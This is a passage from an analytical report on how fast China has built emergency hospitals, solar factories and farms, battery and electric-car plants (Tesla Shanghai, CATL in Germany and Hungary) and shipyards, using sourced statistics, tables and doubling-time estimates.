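China didn't usually match that pace. In 2020, Beijing took 53 days to rebuild Xiaotangshan with 5,000 workers, though it had the same number of beds as Leishenshan, 1,600. A 200-bed project in Shanghai took 22 days and a 404-bed one in Guiyang took 20. These cities may have been in less of a hurry. But Zhao and He chose widely publicized cases, so their list probably favors fast projects. In Hong Kong in 2022, builders needed 51 days for a temporary 1,000-bed hospital and a 10,000-bed isolation site, according to Chen, Jiang and colleagues in *Rapid construction of modular buildings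 for emergencies*.

### Why an ordinary hospital takes years

Chen and colleagues estimate that a hospital of Leishenshan's size normally takes three to five years to build in China. Some take longer. In Huanggang, a city near Wuhan, construction of a new 1,000-bed hospital campus began in 2013. Builders finished the structures in 2016 and were still completing the interior in January 2020, for an opening planned for May. When the epidemic arrived, officials put the campus into use as a quarantine hospital on 28 January. The hospital took days or seven years to open, depending on whether the count includes the earlier construction.

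Permits and contracts explain part of the gap, but the buildings are also very different. Leishenshan had no outpatient or emergency department, treated one disease, and only needed to last for the epidemic. A permanent hospital has to serve every kind of patient for decades, so its architects cannot design it around whichever cabins are available at the time.

### Concentrating what already exists

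Wuhan got its hospitals by drawing on capacity that China already had. Existing production lines made the cabins, the first builders came from other sites, and the doctors and nurses came from hospitals in other provinces. China sent an unusual number of cabins, cranes and nurses to one city, but it had no more cabin factories, cranes or nurses when Leishenshan opened than it had two weeks earlier.

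This works best for a small number of projects. China repeated it, and *Country Parks as Sites of Emergency Medical Facility* counts 39 facilities nationwide on the Xiaotangshan model. But a hundred hospitals like Leishenshan, started on the same day, would need about a million workers at the peak and 300,000 prefabricated units within two weeks. At that scale the limit would be how fast factories could make the units, and the Wuhan record contains no evidence about that.

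A government mobilizing for another purpose could probably use the same approach to put up dormitories, warehouses and simple factory shells, or to convert empty buildings. Equipping the factories might also be quick if the machines are in stock or suppliers can make more on existing lines. But ten thousand workers and a set of old drawings won't help much if somebody first has to design the machines or build the plants that make them.

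## Timing solar factories and solar farms

Wuhan's builders got their hospital rooms from factories that already existed. In solar power, Chinese companies had to build the factories too, and China began installing panels in large numbers only later. The two buildouts should be timed separately, but they are easy to confuse because both are measured in gigawatts (GW). A 10 GW factory can make 10 GW of panels every year, while a 10 GW solar farm can deliver up to 10 GW of power in strong sunshine.

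### From European subsidies to Chinese factories

Solar panels are made in four main stages. Chemical plants purify silicon into polysilicon. Wafer factories melt the polysilicon, grow it into large crystals and slice the crystals into thin wafers. Cell factories turn each wafer into a cell, which converts light into electricity. Module factories wire the cells together behind glass to make a finished panel, or module.

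Chinese solar exporters got much of their early business from European subsidies. Germany's renewable energy law of 2000 guaranteed owners of solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for 20 years, and Spain and Italy later ran generous schemes too. Companies such as Suntech, which Shi Zhengrong founded in Wuxi in 2001, grew by selling to these markets. Few of the panels stayed in China. Yicai Global's *China's Solar Power Capacity Soars 40,000-Fold in 16 Years* (2026) puts the country's installed solar capacity at 1,200 GW in 2025, which implies only 0.03 GW in 2009, about as much as one small solar farm. In 2010, China had more than half of the world's capacity for making cells and modules.

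Companies based in the OECD's mostly rich member countries, such as Germany, Japan and the United States, quickly lost their lead in solar modules. Their share of the market fell from 80% in 2005 to less than 10% in 2023, according to the OECD's *Subsidies and the solar panel industry* (2026). China took longer to catch up in polysilicon. The table's market shares come from PV Tech's *Global solar PV manufacturing capacity could meet deployment needs in 2030*, and its factory capacities come from the China Photovoltaic Industry Association (CPIA), as reported in TaiyangNews' *CPIA* (2026).

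| Stage | China's share, 2010 | China's share, 2022 | Chinese capacity, end of 2020 | Chinese capacity, end of 2025 | Doubling time, 2020–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | under 30% | over 75% | 460,000 tonnes | 3.5 million tonnes | 20 months |
| Wafers | about 80% | over 95% | 240 GW | 1,500 GW | 23 months |
| Cells | 55–60% | 85% | 201 GW | 1,400 GW | 21 months |
| Modules | 55–60% | 80% | 244 GW | 1,100 GW | 28 months |

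China now has 80% to 95% of world capacity, depending on the stage of production. Counting from the first exporters around 2001, China took about twenty years to dominate the whole chain. The sevenfold growth in cell factories after 2020 came at the end of that period, when Chinese companies already had the customers and the know-how. The world's ten largest makers of solar manufacturing equipment were also in China by then, according to the International Energy Agency's *China currently dominates global solar PV supply chains*.

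### How long the factories took

Denain and Rivière's usual figure for a new factory in China, 10 to 12 months, is a reasonable starting point. Industry totals don't record how long each solar plant took to build, but shortages suggest which stage was slowest. At the end of 2021 the world had at least twice as much wafer and cell capacity as it needed, while polysilicon was so scarce that its price had quadrupled in a year. Polysilicon plants run at high, precisely controlled temperatures, and electricity makes up over 40% of their costs. They probably take longer to build than module factories, which mostly assemble parts made by other companies.

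Not all module factories could get silicon in 2021, so an estimate based on the number of factories would have overestimated panel output. Companies responded to the high silicon price by adding polysilicon capacity, which grew faster over the five years than capacity at any other stage.

Cell capacity grew by an average of 47% a year. If a cell factory takes about a year to build, companies must have had nearly half as much capacity under construction as in operation throughout the five years. In early 2023, 11 of the world's 12 largest solar factory expansions were Chinese, at roughly 20 to 30 GW per site, while American and European ones were 1 to 3 GW, according to Climate Energy Finance (2023). Across wafers, cells and modules, Chinese companies added an average of about 660 GW of capacity a year from 2021 to 2025, equivalent to 22 to 33 of those largest expansions every year.

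China's solar cell factories changed technology as they multiplied. In early 2021, n-type cells, a newer and more efficient type, had a single-digit share of the Chinese market, and CPIA projected that they would have 97% in 2025. Companies may have converted some old lines, but the cell factories of 2020 made up only a seventh of the 2025 total, so new factories could have accounted for most of the switch.

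Building the solar factories was surprisingly cheap, at least at first. The IEA estimates that China invested over $50 billion in new solar manufacturing from 2011 to 2022, about ten times as much as Europe. By comparison, China's railway builders spent $88 billion in 2009 alone. The larger solar expansion after 2022 must have cost much more.

### How much the state contributed

The OECD compared subsidies in 15 industries from 2005 to 2024 and found that makers of solar cells and modules received the most relative to revenue, an average of 3.2% against 0.9% across all 15. Chinese producers received by far the largest amounts. The subsidies were grants, income-tax concessions and below-market loans. pv magazine's *The world's magical $21 billion investment* (2026) identifies the loans and grants as the most common forms in China. Grants rose sharply after 2020 and stayed high in 2024, even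 as tax concessions and below-market loans fell.

A subsidy of 3.2% of sales is too small to explain the cost gap with other countries. In 2022, making a panel in China cost 35% less than in Europe, 20% less than in the United States and 10% less than in India. The IEA attributes these gaps to differences in energy, labour, investment and overhead costs.

The state also lowered some of those costs. Much of the industry is in Xinjiang and Jiangsu, where the government sets favourable tariffs for coal-fired electricity. Chinese polysilicon makers typically paid around $75 per megawatt-hour, almost 30% below the world average for industry. Local governments could also offer cheap land. The timing of support matters too, because even a modest grant can keep a company open through a slump that closes its foreign competitors.

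Still, companies made most of the decisions about what to build. CPIA counts more than 250 solar policies between 2021 and 2025, but a planner probably wouldn't have chosen to build 1,400 GW of cell capacity, about twice what the world installs in a year. Much of that capacity is now idle and manufacturers are losing money, which fits the pattern of easy entry that Fang and colleagues found. State support probably explains most of the rush to build factories and the reluctance to stop, but competition between companies probably did more to make panels cheap.

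### Solar farms from 2009 to 2026

China's own use of solar power grew later. CPIA estimates that about 80% of the 1,200 GW installed at the end of 2025 was less than five years old, which implies a total of about 240 GW at the end of 2020. The latest figure, in Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026), is 1,330 GW at the end of October 2026, up 16.3% in a year. All of these are official figures in GW AC, a unit explained later in this section.

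| Period | Capacity at start | Capacity at end | Added per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2009 to end of 2020 | 0.03 GW | about 240 GW | 22 GW | 10 months |
| End of 2020 to end of 2025 | about 240 GW | 1,200 GW | 190 GW | 2 years 2 months |
| October 2025 to October 2026 | 1,140 GW | 1,330 GW | 190 GW | 4 years 7 months |

The doubling time in the first row is ten months mostly because the starting total was tiny. In the other two rows, developers added the same amount each year, but the total they were adding to was much larger in the last row.

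Annual installations also rose steeply during 2021–25, which the average doesn't show. Developers added 277 GW in 2024 and a record 315 GW in 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *China Sets New Annual Solar PV Installation Record In 2025* (2026). SMM's *NEA* (2026) gives a slightly later official count of 317 GW for 2025, with 164 GW from large plants and 153 GW from "distributed" systems, mostly on rooftops and other small sites. Nearly half the new capacity therefore came from small projects that separate crews could build in parallel. Even large solar farms have no part comparable to a mountain tunnel, which can delay a whole railway.

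### The deadline of May 2025

Until June 2025, new solar projects in China could get 15- to 20-year contracts at their province's benchmark price for coal power, according to the IEA's *Renewable electricity*. Solar had become cheap enough to make these contracts very profitable. In February 2025 the government announced that projects finished after May would no longer get them.

Under the new system, provinces auction contracts for difference, which cover a limited amount of power. A generator with a contract sells its electricity on the market and receives a top-up if the market price is below an agreed "strike price". If the market price is higher, the generator normally pays back the excess. Power without a contract earns only the market price.

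Developers hurried to finish projects under the old rules. Patel (2026), in *Chart*, reports that China added 45 GW in April 2025, 93 GW in May and 14 GW in June. August was the slowest month in almost three years, according to Mercom India's *China's Solar Growth Rebounds in October with 12.6 GW New Capacity* (2025). The industry association, CPIA, underestimated the rush. It forecast 215 to 255 GW for the year in February and raised this to 270 to 300 GW in July, but China added 315 GW, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026).

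May's figure works out at 3 GW a day, or over 1,100 GW a year if sustained. But officials count a solar farm when it connects to the grid, so the May total includes work done over many earlier months. The deadline came less than four months after the announcement, so developers had probably planned or started most of the large plants before February. The May total is good evidence that Chinese developers can finish projects already under way earlier than planned, but much weaker evidence of how fast they could complete a new batch from scratch.

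### The fall in 2026

Solar additions fell 56% from a year earlier in March 2026, to 9 GW, and 79% in April, to 10 GW. The April figure exaggerates the decline because April 2025 was part of the rush.

Comparing the first ten months of each year is fairer. The 2022 figure below is from PV Tech's *China installed 58.2GW of solar in first ten months of 2022* (2022), and the 2023 figure is from Shaw and Thompson's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2023). pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2025) gives the 2025 total and its growth rate, which together imply the 2024 figure. For 2026, the nine-month total is from *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026), and the October figure of 12.86 GW is from *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026).

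| January to October | Solar added (GW AC) |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 58 |
| 2023 | 143 |
| 2024 | about 182 |
| 2025 | 253 |
| 2026 | 124 |

The average for 2025 and 2026 is 188 GW, close to the 2024 figure. A simple reading is that the deadline moved about 65 GW from 2026 into 2025 and that underlying growth had stopped. October 2026 was 2% above October 2025, when the rush was over, but 37% below October 2024, which fits this reading.

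The deadline wasn't the only cause. In *盈利逻辑逆转下的光伏变局，行业拐点何时到来*, Li (2026) reports that Tao Ye, deputy director of the planning agency's renewable energy centre, regards the early rush as the immediate trigger but lower expected profits as the main problem. Average auction prices were more than 14% below the old benchmark. In the northern province of Shanxi, solar power sold at midday for 32% of the benchmark, because every panel in the area produces most at the same time.

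As a rough example, suppose the coal benchmark is 100, so a solar farm earned 100 for each unit of power under the old rules. If it now wins a contract at 86 for half its output and sells the other half at Shanxi's midday price of 32, it earns an average of 59 per unit, a cut of 41%. Few projects would do quite this badly, because they produce some of their power in the morning and late afternoon, when prices are higher. But a bank deciding on a 15-year loan has to consider the possibility.

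CPIA forecast that China would install 180 to 240 GW of solar in 2026. By the summer, forecasts had dropped to 160 to 200 GW, according to PV Tech's *China adds 14.1GW solar PV in July as renewables installations rebound* (2026). To reach 180 GW, the bottom of CPIA's range, developers would have to install about 56 GW in November and December, when they usually rush to meet year-end deadlines. They installed 62 GW in those months of 2025.

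### Speed that depends on a price guarantee

Monthly installations fell by almost 90% between May 2025 and April 2026, although China still had the panel factories and presumably most of the installers. The price that developers could count on had changed. David Fishman of the consultancy Lantau Group wrote in a LinkedIn post, which Patel quotes, that developers and banks were still working out how to finance projects without guaranteed revenue. Meanwhile, exports of solar cells reached a record in March 2026 and were 60% higher in April than a year before, helped by high energy prices during the conflict between Iran and the United States.

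The fall in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of a physical limit on what China could build in an emergency. China has already built 315 GW in a year. The government could bring back generous contracts, and experience in 2025 suggests that developers with projects ready would respond within months. However, the 2025 rush used up many of the ready projects, so a second rush might start more slowly.

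The electricity grid would also limit it. Li reports that Tao said at an industry conference in November 2026 that the grid is nearing the limit of how much solar power it can absorb, that land costs and taxes are rising, and that lenders have become cautious. A price guarantee can protect a developer from a midday price of 32% of the benchmark, but it doesn't create demand for the extra power.

The government currently plans to have at least 2,800 GW of combined wind and solar capacity by 2030. According to *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026), this requires adding about 190 GW a year, less than half the 434 GW added in 2025. The IEA expects China to beat the target by almost 30%. CPIA thinks solar additions alone could return to 270 to 320 GW a year by 2030.

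### Why 315 GW and 415 GW describe the same year

Solar panels produce direct current (DC), which inverters convert into the alternating current (AC) that the grid uses. A solar farm's DC size is the combined rated output of its panels, and its AC size is the most its inverters can send out. Developers often install more panels than the inverters could handle at full output, because panels rarely reach their rating and the extra ones bring the inverters closer to full output in weak light. A farm with 130 megawatts (MW) of panels and 100 MW of inverters can therefore be listed as either 130 MW DC or 100 MW AC.

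China's official figure for new solar capacity in 2025 is 315 GW AC. *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026), from the IEA's photovoltaic programme (IEA PVPS), gives 415 GW, which is the top of the programme's range. TaiyangNews' *IEA PVPS* (2026) explains that the bottom of the range, 349.8 GW, rests on official data, and the top adds 65.2 GW based on assumptions about how many extra panels large solar farms have.

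Other estimates fall in between. The think tank Ember estimates 378 GW DC, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV installations reached 647GW in 2025* (2026), and the trade association SolarPower Europe estimates 382 GW, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) gives nearly 370 GW.

| Estimate for China in 2025 | GW | Compared with the official figure |
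|---|---|---|
| Official, AC | 315 | 1.00 |
| IEA PVPS, low | 350 | 1.11 |
| IEA | nearly 370 | 1.17 |
| Ember, DC | 378 | 1.20 |
| SolarPower Europe | 382 | 1.21 |
| IEA PVPS, high | 415 | 1.32 |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is 100 GW, more than twice what the United States installed that year. It is most misleading when someone compares two years using figures from different rows. Comparing the official 277 GW for 2024 with 415 GW for 2025 suggests growth of 50%, but the official growth rate was 14%. Comparing 415 GW with CPIA's forecast for 2026 suggests a fall of 42% to 57%, but CPIA expected a fall of 24% to 43%.

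Factory capacity is normally given in DC, since a module factory sells panels and not inverters. The right comparison for China's 1,100 GW of module capacity is therefore Ember's 378 GW, not the official 315 GW.

### From nameplate to average power

A solar farm reaches its nameplate capacity only in strong sun and produces nothing at night. To get its average power, multiply the nameplate by the share of the year's theoretical maximum that the panels deliver:

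average power = nameplate capacity × share delivered

World figures give a rough value for that share. Solar panels generated about 2,800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), which is an average of about 320 GW over the year's 8,760 hours. According to the IEA, world capacity grew from about 2,200 GW to 2,800 GW during the year, so the midpoint was 2,500 GW.

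320 GW / 2,500 GW = about 13%

Applying this 13% to the IEA's figure for China, nearly 370 GW, gives an average output of about 47 GW from the panels installed in 2025. Applying it to the official figure of 315 GW gives 40 GW, which is probably too low, because the 13% is based on the IEA's way of counting capacity, which produces higher totals. Sunshine and grid conditions in China also differ from the world average, so the estimate can't be much more precise than 40 to 50 GW.

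That is still a lot of power to add in one year, equal to about 50 one-gigawatt nuclear reactors running 90% of the time. But it's about an eighth of the headline figure. China's national statistics show a similar gap between capacity and output. Wind and solar made up 47% of the country's generating capacity at the end of 2025 but produced 23.9% of its electricity that year. Solar capacity overtook coal capacity in July 2026, at 1,286 GW to 1,285 GW, although coal plants can also run at night.

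A solar-powered factory or data centre that runs around the clock would need storage or another source of power at night. China plans to have 300 GW of batteries and other new types of storage by 2030, able to run at full power for about three hours on average. Together they could hold roughly 900 GWh, less than the 1,100 GWh or so that the panels from 2025 alone produce on an average day.

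## Timing battery and electric-car factories

China can plan for so much storage because its companies have already learned to make batteries for cars. Battery output grew about as fast after 2020 as solar cell capacity did. In their early years, solar exporters relied on European subsidies, while battery makers sold mostly to Chinese car and bus companies, whose customers got subsidies from the Chinese government.

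### Two decades of preparation

The Chinese government began funding electric-vehicle research on a large scale in 2001, through a national technology programme called 863. The government funded battery, hybrid and fuel-cell vehicles together because nobody knew which would succeed. Wan Gang, an engineer who had worked for Audi in Germany, led the electric-vehicle project and became science minister in 2007.

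In 2009 the government started subsidizing electric buses, taxis and other public vehicles in 13 pilot cities, later 25. In 2010 it extended the subsidies to private buyers in a few of those cities, at up to 60,000 yuan (about $9,000) per electric car. By the end of 2012 the programme probably looked like a failure. The government had wanted factories able to make 500,000 electric and hybrid vehicles a year by 2011, but companies sold only about 8,000 electric and plug-in vehicles that year and 13,000 in 2012.

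Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). As late as 2015, nearly half of the world's battery demand came from phones, laptops and other portable electronics. China's two largest battery companies, CATL and BYD, both have roots in making batteries for such devices. BYD started by making phone batteries in Shenzhen in 1995 and bought a carmaker in 2003. Zeng Yuqun, who founded CATL in 2011, had earlier helped build a phone-battery company that now belongs to TDK of Japan.

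In 2015 the industry ministry began publishing a list of approved battery makers, and carmakers needed a listed battery to be sure of the subsidy. By mid-2016 the list had 57 companies. It left out LG and Samsung of South Korea, although both had just opened battery factories in China. By the time the ministry dropped the list in 2019, CATL had become the world's largest maker of electric-vehicle batteries.

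This protection may have mattered as much as the cash, since it kept the strongest foreign competitors out of a fast-growing market for about four years. But it can't fully explain why CATL and BYD did well, because many of the other companies on the list failed or stayed small.

CATL no longer appears to need government support. Its operating margin was 18% in 2025, according to the IEA, while LG Energy Solution and Panasonic's battery business would reportedly have lost money in 2024 without American tax credits.

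The surge after 2020 came about 19 years after the first large research programme and 11 years after the first pilot cities. A government could shorten that lead time by skipping the fuel cells and the failed pilots, but Chinese companies also needed time to learn how to make good batteries cheaply.

### Output since 2020

The world put 1.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) of batteries into electric vehicles in 2025, enough for 20 million cars with 60-kilowatt-hour batteries. That was more than seven times the 2020 figure. Taking it as exactly seven,

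doubling time = 5 years × ln 2 / ln 7 = 1.8 years, or about 21 months

The IEA also gives growth of almost 30% for 2025 alone and expects almost 3 TWh in 2030 under current policies, so the period can be split.

| Period | Deployed in first year | Deployed in last year | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2024 | 0.17 TWh | 0.93 TWh | 53% | 1 year 8 months |
| 2024 to 2025 | 0.93 TWh | 1.2 TWh | 29% | 2 years 9 months |
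| 2025 to 2030 (forecast) | 1.2 TWh | almost 3 TWh | 20% | 3 years 9 months |

The doubling time for battery output is getting longer, as it did for railways and solar farms. But the railway and solar figures measure the total in place, while the battery figures measure each year's output, which grows only if companies keep adding factories or get more out of the ones they have. Output rose by about 0.19 TWh a year before 2024 and by 0.27 TWh in 2025, so the yearly increase was still getting larger.

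These are world figures, but most of the production is Chinese. China made well over 80% of all batteries in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global battery markets are growing strongly* (2026). Electric vehicles account for a little over 70% of battery use, so the world total was about 1.7 TWh and China's share roughly 1.4 TWh. China also built about 16 million of the nearly 22 million electric cars made worldwide that year, according to the IEA.

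Factory capacity is larger still. The world had over 4 TWh of nameplate capacity at the end of 2025, with over 80% of it in China, so Chinese factories could on paper make at least 3.2 TWh a year, more than twice what they actually made. Chinese capacity grew by just over 25% during 2025:

3.2 TWh − 3.2 TWh / 1.25 = 0.64 TWh added in one year

The first phase of CATL's new plant in Debrecen, Hungary, has a capacity of 40 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year. China added 16 times that capacity in a year when it already had more battery capacity than it could use.

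### From empty shell to full output

A battery factory is a large shed, but its interior has unusually strict requirements. CATL (2022) calls its German plant almost as complex as a chip factory because it needs clean rooms and constant humidity. The comparison overstates the plant's complexity, but humidity control is necessary because damp air ruins lithium-ion cells.

Inside a battery factory, machines mix powders into a paste, spread it on long strips of metal foil, then dry, press and cut the strips. Other machines stack or wind the strips into cells, put the cells in cases and fill them with liquid electrolyte. Each cell then gets a slow first charge and sits in storage, often for a week or more, while technicians check whether it loses charge.

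Once the factory shell is built and the machines are installed, engineers have to tune the process. They make trial cells, test them, adjust the coating thickness or dryer temperature, and try again. Each round can take weeks, because a coating fault may not show up until the cell has finished its time in storage.

Small faults add up because a cell has to survive every step. Suppose there are ten steps and each one spoils 3% of the cells. The yield, meaning the share of cells fit for sale, is then

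0.97^10 = 74%

If engineers cut the losses to 1% per step, the yield rises to 90%, about what the IEA thinks a company needs to compete. Average yields in China are well above that, but a new producer often scraps far more than it can afford.

The line also starts slowly. If it runs at 60% of its design speed with a 74% yield, the factory makes 44% of its nameplate output. At 90% speed and 93% yield it makes 84%, almost twice as much, without any new machines. The IEA writes that most battery plants can take more than five years after starting operations to get close to nameplate output. Experienced companies in China are probably faster, but the IEA doesn't give a separate figure for them.

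Extra money helps most with the factory's shell. A company can hire more crews, work at night and start the foundations before the rest of the design is final. It can also order machines early and pay to get them ahead of other buyers, although that stops working if every company does it at once. Workers can train while the building goes up, so staffing needn't add much time. Denain and Rivière estimate that a battery plant needs roughly as many people to run it as to build it, and a car plant two to three times as many.

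Tuning and ramp-up are harder to shorten by spending more. A rich company can hire experienced engineers and copy the settings of a working production line, but it still has to wait for test results. Excluding joint ventures with Asian producers, companies based in North America owned over 35% of American battery capacity in 2025 but made only about 3% of the batteries in electric vehicles sold that year.

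Denain and Rivière estimated in April 2026 that a new factory takes two years or more in most Western countries, and usually 10 to 12 months in China, or 6 to 9 at best. They think the faster range applies if demand is massive and funding is unlimited. Both ranges end at about the start of production, so they exclude the ramp-up that follows. Denain and Rivière were thinking mainly of robot factories, which resemble car plants more than battery plants.

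Western countries can close much of this gap if they have old factories to convert. Denain and Rivière report that Ford switched its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. In 2025, LG Energy Solution, Ford and other companies moved over 50 GWh of American battery capacity to lithium iron phosphate (LFP), a cheaper type of cell that China dominates.

### Tesla in Shanghai

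Tesla's car factory in Shanghai is the usual example of how quickly a factory can be built in China. The project began with Beijing's announcement that it would stop limiting foreign ownership of electric-car makers, according to Techlife News' *Tesla Breaks Ground On Factory In Shanghai* (2019). The main dates below come from Tesla's own reports and from *China-made Tesla Model Y Project was officially launched in Shanghai* (2020), a notice from SHEITC, the city's industry commission.

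| Event | Date | Months since agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla and Shanghai sign the agreement | July 2018 | 0 |
| Tesla secures the land | October 2018 | 3 |
| Groundbreaking | 7 January 2019 | 6 |
| First buildings pass inspection | 19 August 2019 | 13 |
| Trial production under way | by October 2019 | 15 |
| First cars go to Tesla employees | December 2019 | 17 |
| Over 5,000 Model 3 cars a week | by the end of 2020 | 29 |
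| Several months at near full capacity | by the end of 2022 | 53 |

Denain and Rivière's figure of eight months from groundbreaking to trial production would put the first trial cars in early September 2019. That is possible but tight, because Liao (2019), in *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory Wraps Up First Phase*, reported on 21 August that the buildings had just passed inspection and that assembly lines might come next. Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) gives ten months from groundbreaking to "production ready" and reports that workers were already making complete cars on a trial basis. Nine or ten months is therefore a safer figure. The B1M's *Progress on Tesla's Gigafactory in Shanghai Revealed* dates the first site preparation to December 2018, a month before the groundbreaking ceremony.

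Tesla (2020) reported that the factory had shown it could run at more than 3,000 cars a week by the end of 2019. But it had made just under 1,000 cars fit for sale, less than three days' output at that rate, and had only begun making battery packs there in late December. The first phase had a planned capacity of 150,000 cars a year, or about 2,900 a week. Tesla reported passing 5,000 a week during 2020 (*TSLA Q4 2020 Update*), so the original phase took at most a year to ramp up.

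The last row of the table describes a much larger factory. Tesla started making a second model, the Model Y, less than a year after breaking ground on an expansion. By the end of 2022 the whole site had been running near full capacity for several months, according to TradeTheNews' *Reports Q4 $1.19 v $1.09e, Rev $24.3B v $23.8Be*. From its first deliveries in December 2019 to July 2026, the factory made more than 4.5 million cars, according to the Lin-gang Special Area's *Shanghai Gigafactory underpins Tesla's 10-million-EV milestone* (2026).

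Local officials set up a special group in July 2019 to speed up inspections of Tesla's Shanghai factory. The first acceptance certificate came within three days of Tesla's application, a local record according to Global Times' *Tesla's Gigafactory in Shanghai receives first comprehensive acceptance certificate* (2019). An ordinary factory probably wouldn't get this much attention, and officials couldn't give it to hundreds of factories at once.

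They also used the land to hold Tesla to its promises. Tesla paid about $140 million for the site, according to Fortune's *Why Elon Musk’s New Shanghai Gigafactory Is Crucial for Tesla* (2019). The lease required it to invest 14.08 billion yuan over five years and to generate 2.23 billion yuan ($323 million) a year in taxes from the end of 2023, or give the land back, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla to Pay China $323 Million a Year in Taxes* (2019).

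Tesla saved time by opening its Shanghai plant before the site was complete. The workshops for seats, powertrains and motors weren't due until March 2020, months after the first cars, according to plans reported in Monika's *Tesla Gigafactory 3 in Shanghai said to complete four major workshops*. Tesla had also already learned how to make the Model 3 during a difficult ramp-up in California. The Shanghai plant cost about 65% less per unit of capacity than the American production system for the same car, and some of that saving must have come from not repeating old mistakes.

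Tesla's second plant in Shanghai makes large storage batteries for power grids. Officials began handling the project under a simplified approvals package in December 2023, according to the Lin-gang Special Area's *New Tesla Shanghai energy storage factory gets go-ahead* (2024). Construction started on 23 May 2024, and the plant made its first product nine months later. Experience from the car factory didn't make the second plant much faster, which suggests that seven to nine months is close to the minimum for a large new plant, even with a helpful city government.

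### CATL in Europe

CATL's two European plants help separate the skill of Chinese companies from the advantages of building in China. CATL announced the first, in Arnstadt, Germany, in 2018. According to *German plant for Chinese battery maker* (Hayes, 2019), CATL broke ground in October 2019 and expected to start production early in 2022. The first cells made under series conditions came off the line in December 2022, which CATL (2022) called "as scheduled".

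The Hungarian plant in Debrecen is larger and has not progressed any faster. Evertiq's *CATL starts trial cell production in Debrecen* (2026) dates the announcement to August 2022 and the start of construction to summer 2023. Trial production began on two lines on 22 September 2026.

| Plant | Construction begins | Production begins | Construction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Shanghai (cars) | January 2019 | by October 2019 (trial) | 9 to 10 months |
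| Tesla, Shanghai (storage batteries) | May 2024 | early 2025 | 9 months |
| CATL, Arnstadt (cells) | October 2019 | December 2022 (series) | 38 months |
| CATL, Debrecen (cells) | summer 2023 | September 2026 (trial) | about 39 months |

CATL, the world's largest battery maker, took about four times as long to get a factory running in Europe as Tesla took in Shanghai. Tesla was slower in Europe too. In October 2019 it was close to choosing a European site and hoped to start production there in 2021, but its German factory did not open until March 2022. By the end of that year the factory was making just over 3,000 cars a week, a rate Tesla had demonstrated in Shanghai within a year of breaking ground.

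So most of the speed seems to come from the location rather than the company. The comparison is imperfect because making cells is harder than assembling cars and the pandemic disrupted both German projects. A better test would compare Arnstadt with a CATL cell plant in China. If CATL builds there in the 10 to 12 months that Denain and Rivière give as usual for China, Arnstadt took more than three times as long.

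Permits are an obvious possible cause of delay, and they did cause trouble at CATL's battery plant in Debrecen. Hungary's supreme court annulled one of the plant's basic permits in November 2023, according to Hungary Today's *Court Ruling Could Grind Chinese Electric Battery Plant Construction to a Halt* (2023). Two years later the building was finished and the machines were in place, according to Debrecen Sun's *CATL to launch battery cell production in Debrecen* (2025), and CATL hoped to start series production in March or April 2026. The plant didn't get its occupancy permit until August.

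electrive's *CATL sources battery components from China instead of Debrecen* (2026) reports that the delay forced Mercedes-Benz to get packs for a new electric van from China rather than from Debrecen as planned, with CATL paying the extra cost. The reported causes of the delay were pending approvals and stricter environmental rules around a change of government. In May 2026 a green liquid leaked from the plant, and environmental authorities investigated. CATL said the liquid was dye for routine leak tests.

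Still, the wait at the end accounts for at most nine of the 39 months. Building the plant and installing the machines took about 30 months, nearly three times the usual Chinese figure. The court case may have slowed that work, and CATL may not have been in a great hurry, but slower construction must explain a good part of the difference.

Skilled workers and nearby equipment makers matter more after the machines arrive. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies work, records that 400 skilled Chinese workers flew in to help 600 German colleagues start the Arnstadt line. The IEA finds that even experienced companies ramp up more slowly where the battery industry is young, because fewer specialized workers and equipment makers are nearby to fix problems quickly. In China, an engineer with a faulty coating machine can often get help from its manufacturer without waiting for someone to travel a long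 way.

A Chinese government mobilizing its own economy would have all these advantages, at least for products its factories already make. New kinds of battery have taken longer, even in China. The first car with a sodium-ion battery, which uses no lithium, went on sale there in late 2023. When the IEA published its 2026 outlook, the world's capacity for making sodium-ion cells was still just over 1% of its lithium-ion capacity. All-solid-state batteries replace the liquid electrolyte with a solid one. BYD plans to start selling its first car with one in 2027 but doesn't expect mass production until 2030.

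## Timing shipyards, merchant ships and warships

Chinese shipyards expanded by building types of ship that Japanese and South Korean yards had made for decades, whereas sodium-ion and solid-state batteries were new to everyone. The shipyards' record mostly shows how quickly a country can copy a mature product and build it in large numbers. It is also directly relevant to military mobilization, because some of the yards that build container ships and tankers also build warships.

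### From under 5% to more than half of world output

In 2000 Chinese yards built less than 5% of the world's merchant ships by tonnage, according to *Ship Wars* (Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs, 2025), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Over the next ten years the number of active yards rose from 46 to 296 and their combined annual output grew 38-fold, doubling about every two years. Since the number of yards grew only about sixfold, the average yard's output must also have risen about sixfold.

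World shipbuilding output peaked in 2011 and then fell sharply. In 2025 Chinese yards completed 53.69 million deadweight tons (dwt, the weight a ship can carry), 56% of the world total, according to official figures in TRT World's *China remains the world's top shipbuilder in 2025*. Xinhua's *前9个月我国造船三大指标全面增长* (2026) reports that they completed 58.05 million dwt in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

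People quote very different figures for China's share, depending on what they count and in which unit. The order figure below, in compensated gross tonnage (CGT), comes from *Chinese Shipyards Double Their New Order Volume in First Half of 2026* (The Maritime Executive, 2026), and the matching orderbook figure comes from *China Dominates as Global Shipbuilding Orderbook Hits Record* (Zou, 2026).

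| What is counted | Period | Unit | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships completed | 2025 | Gross tonnage | just over 53% |
| Ships completed | 2025 | dwt | 56% |
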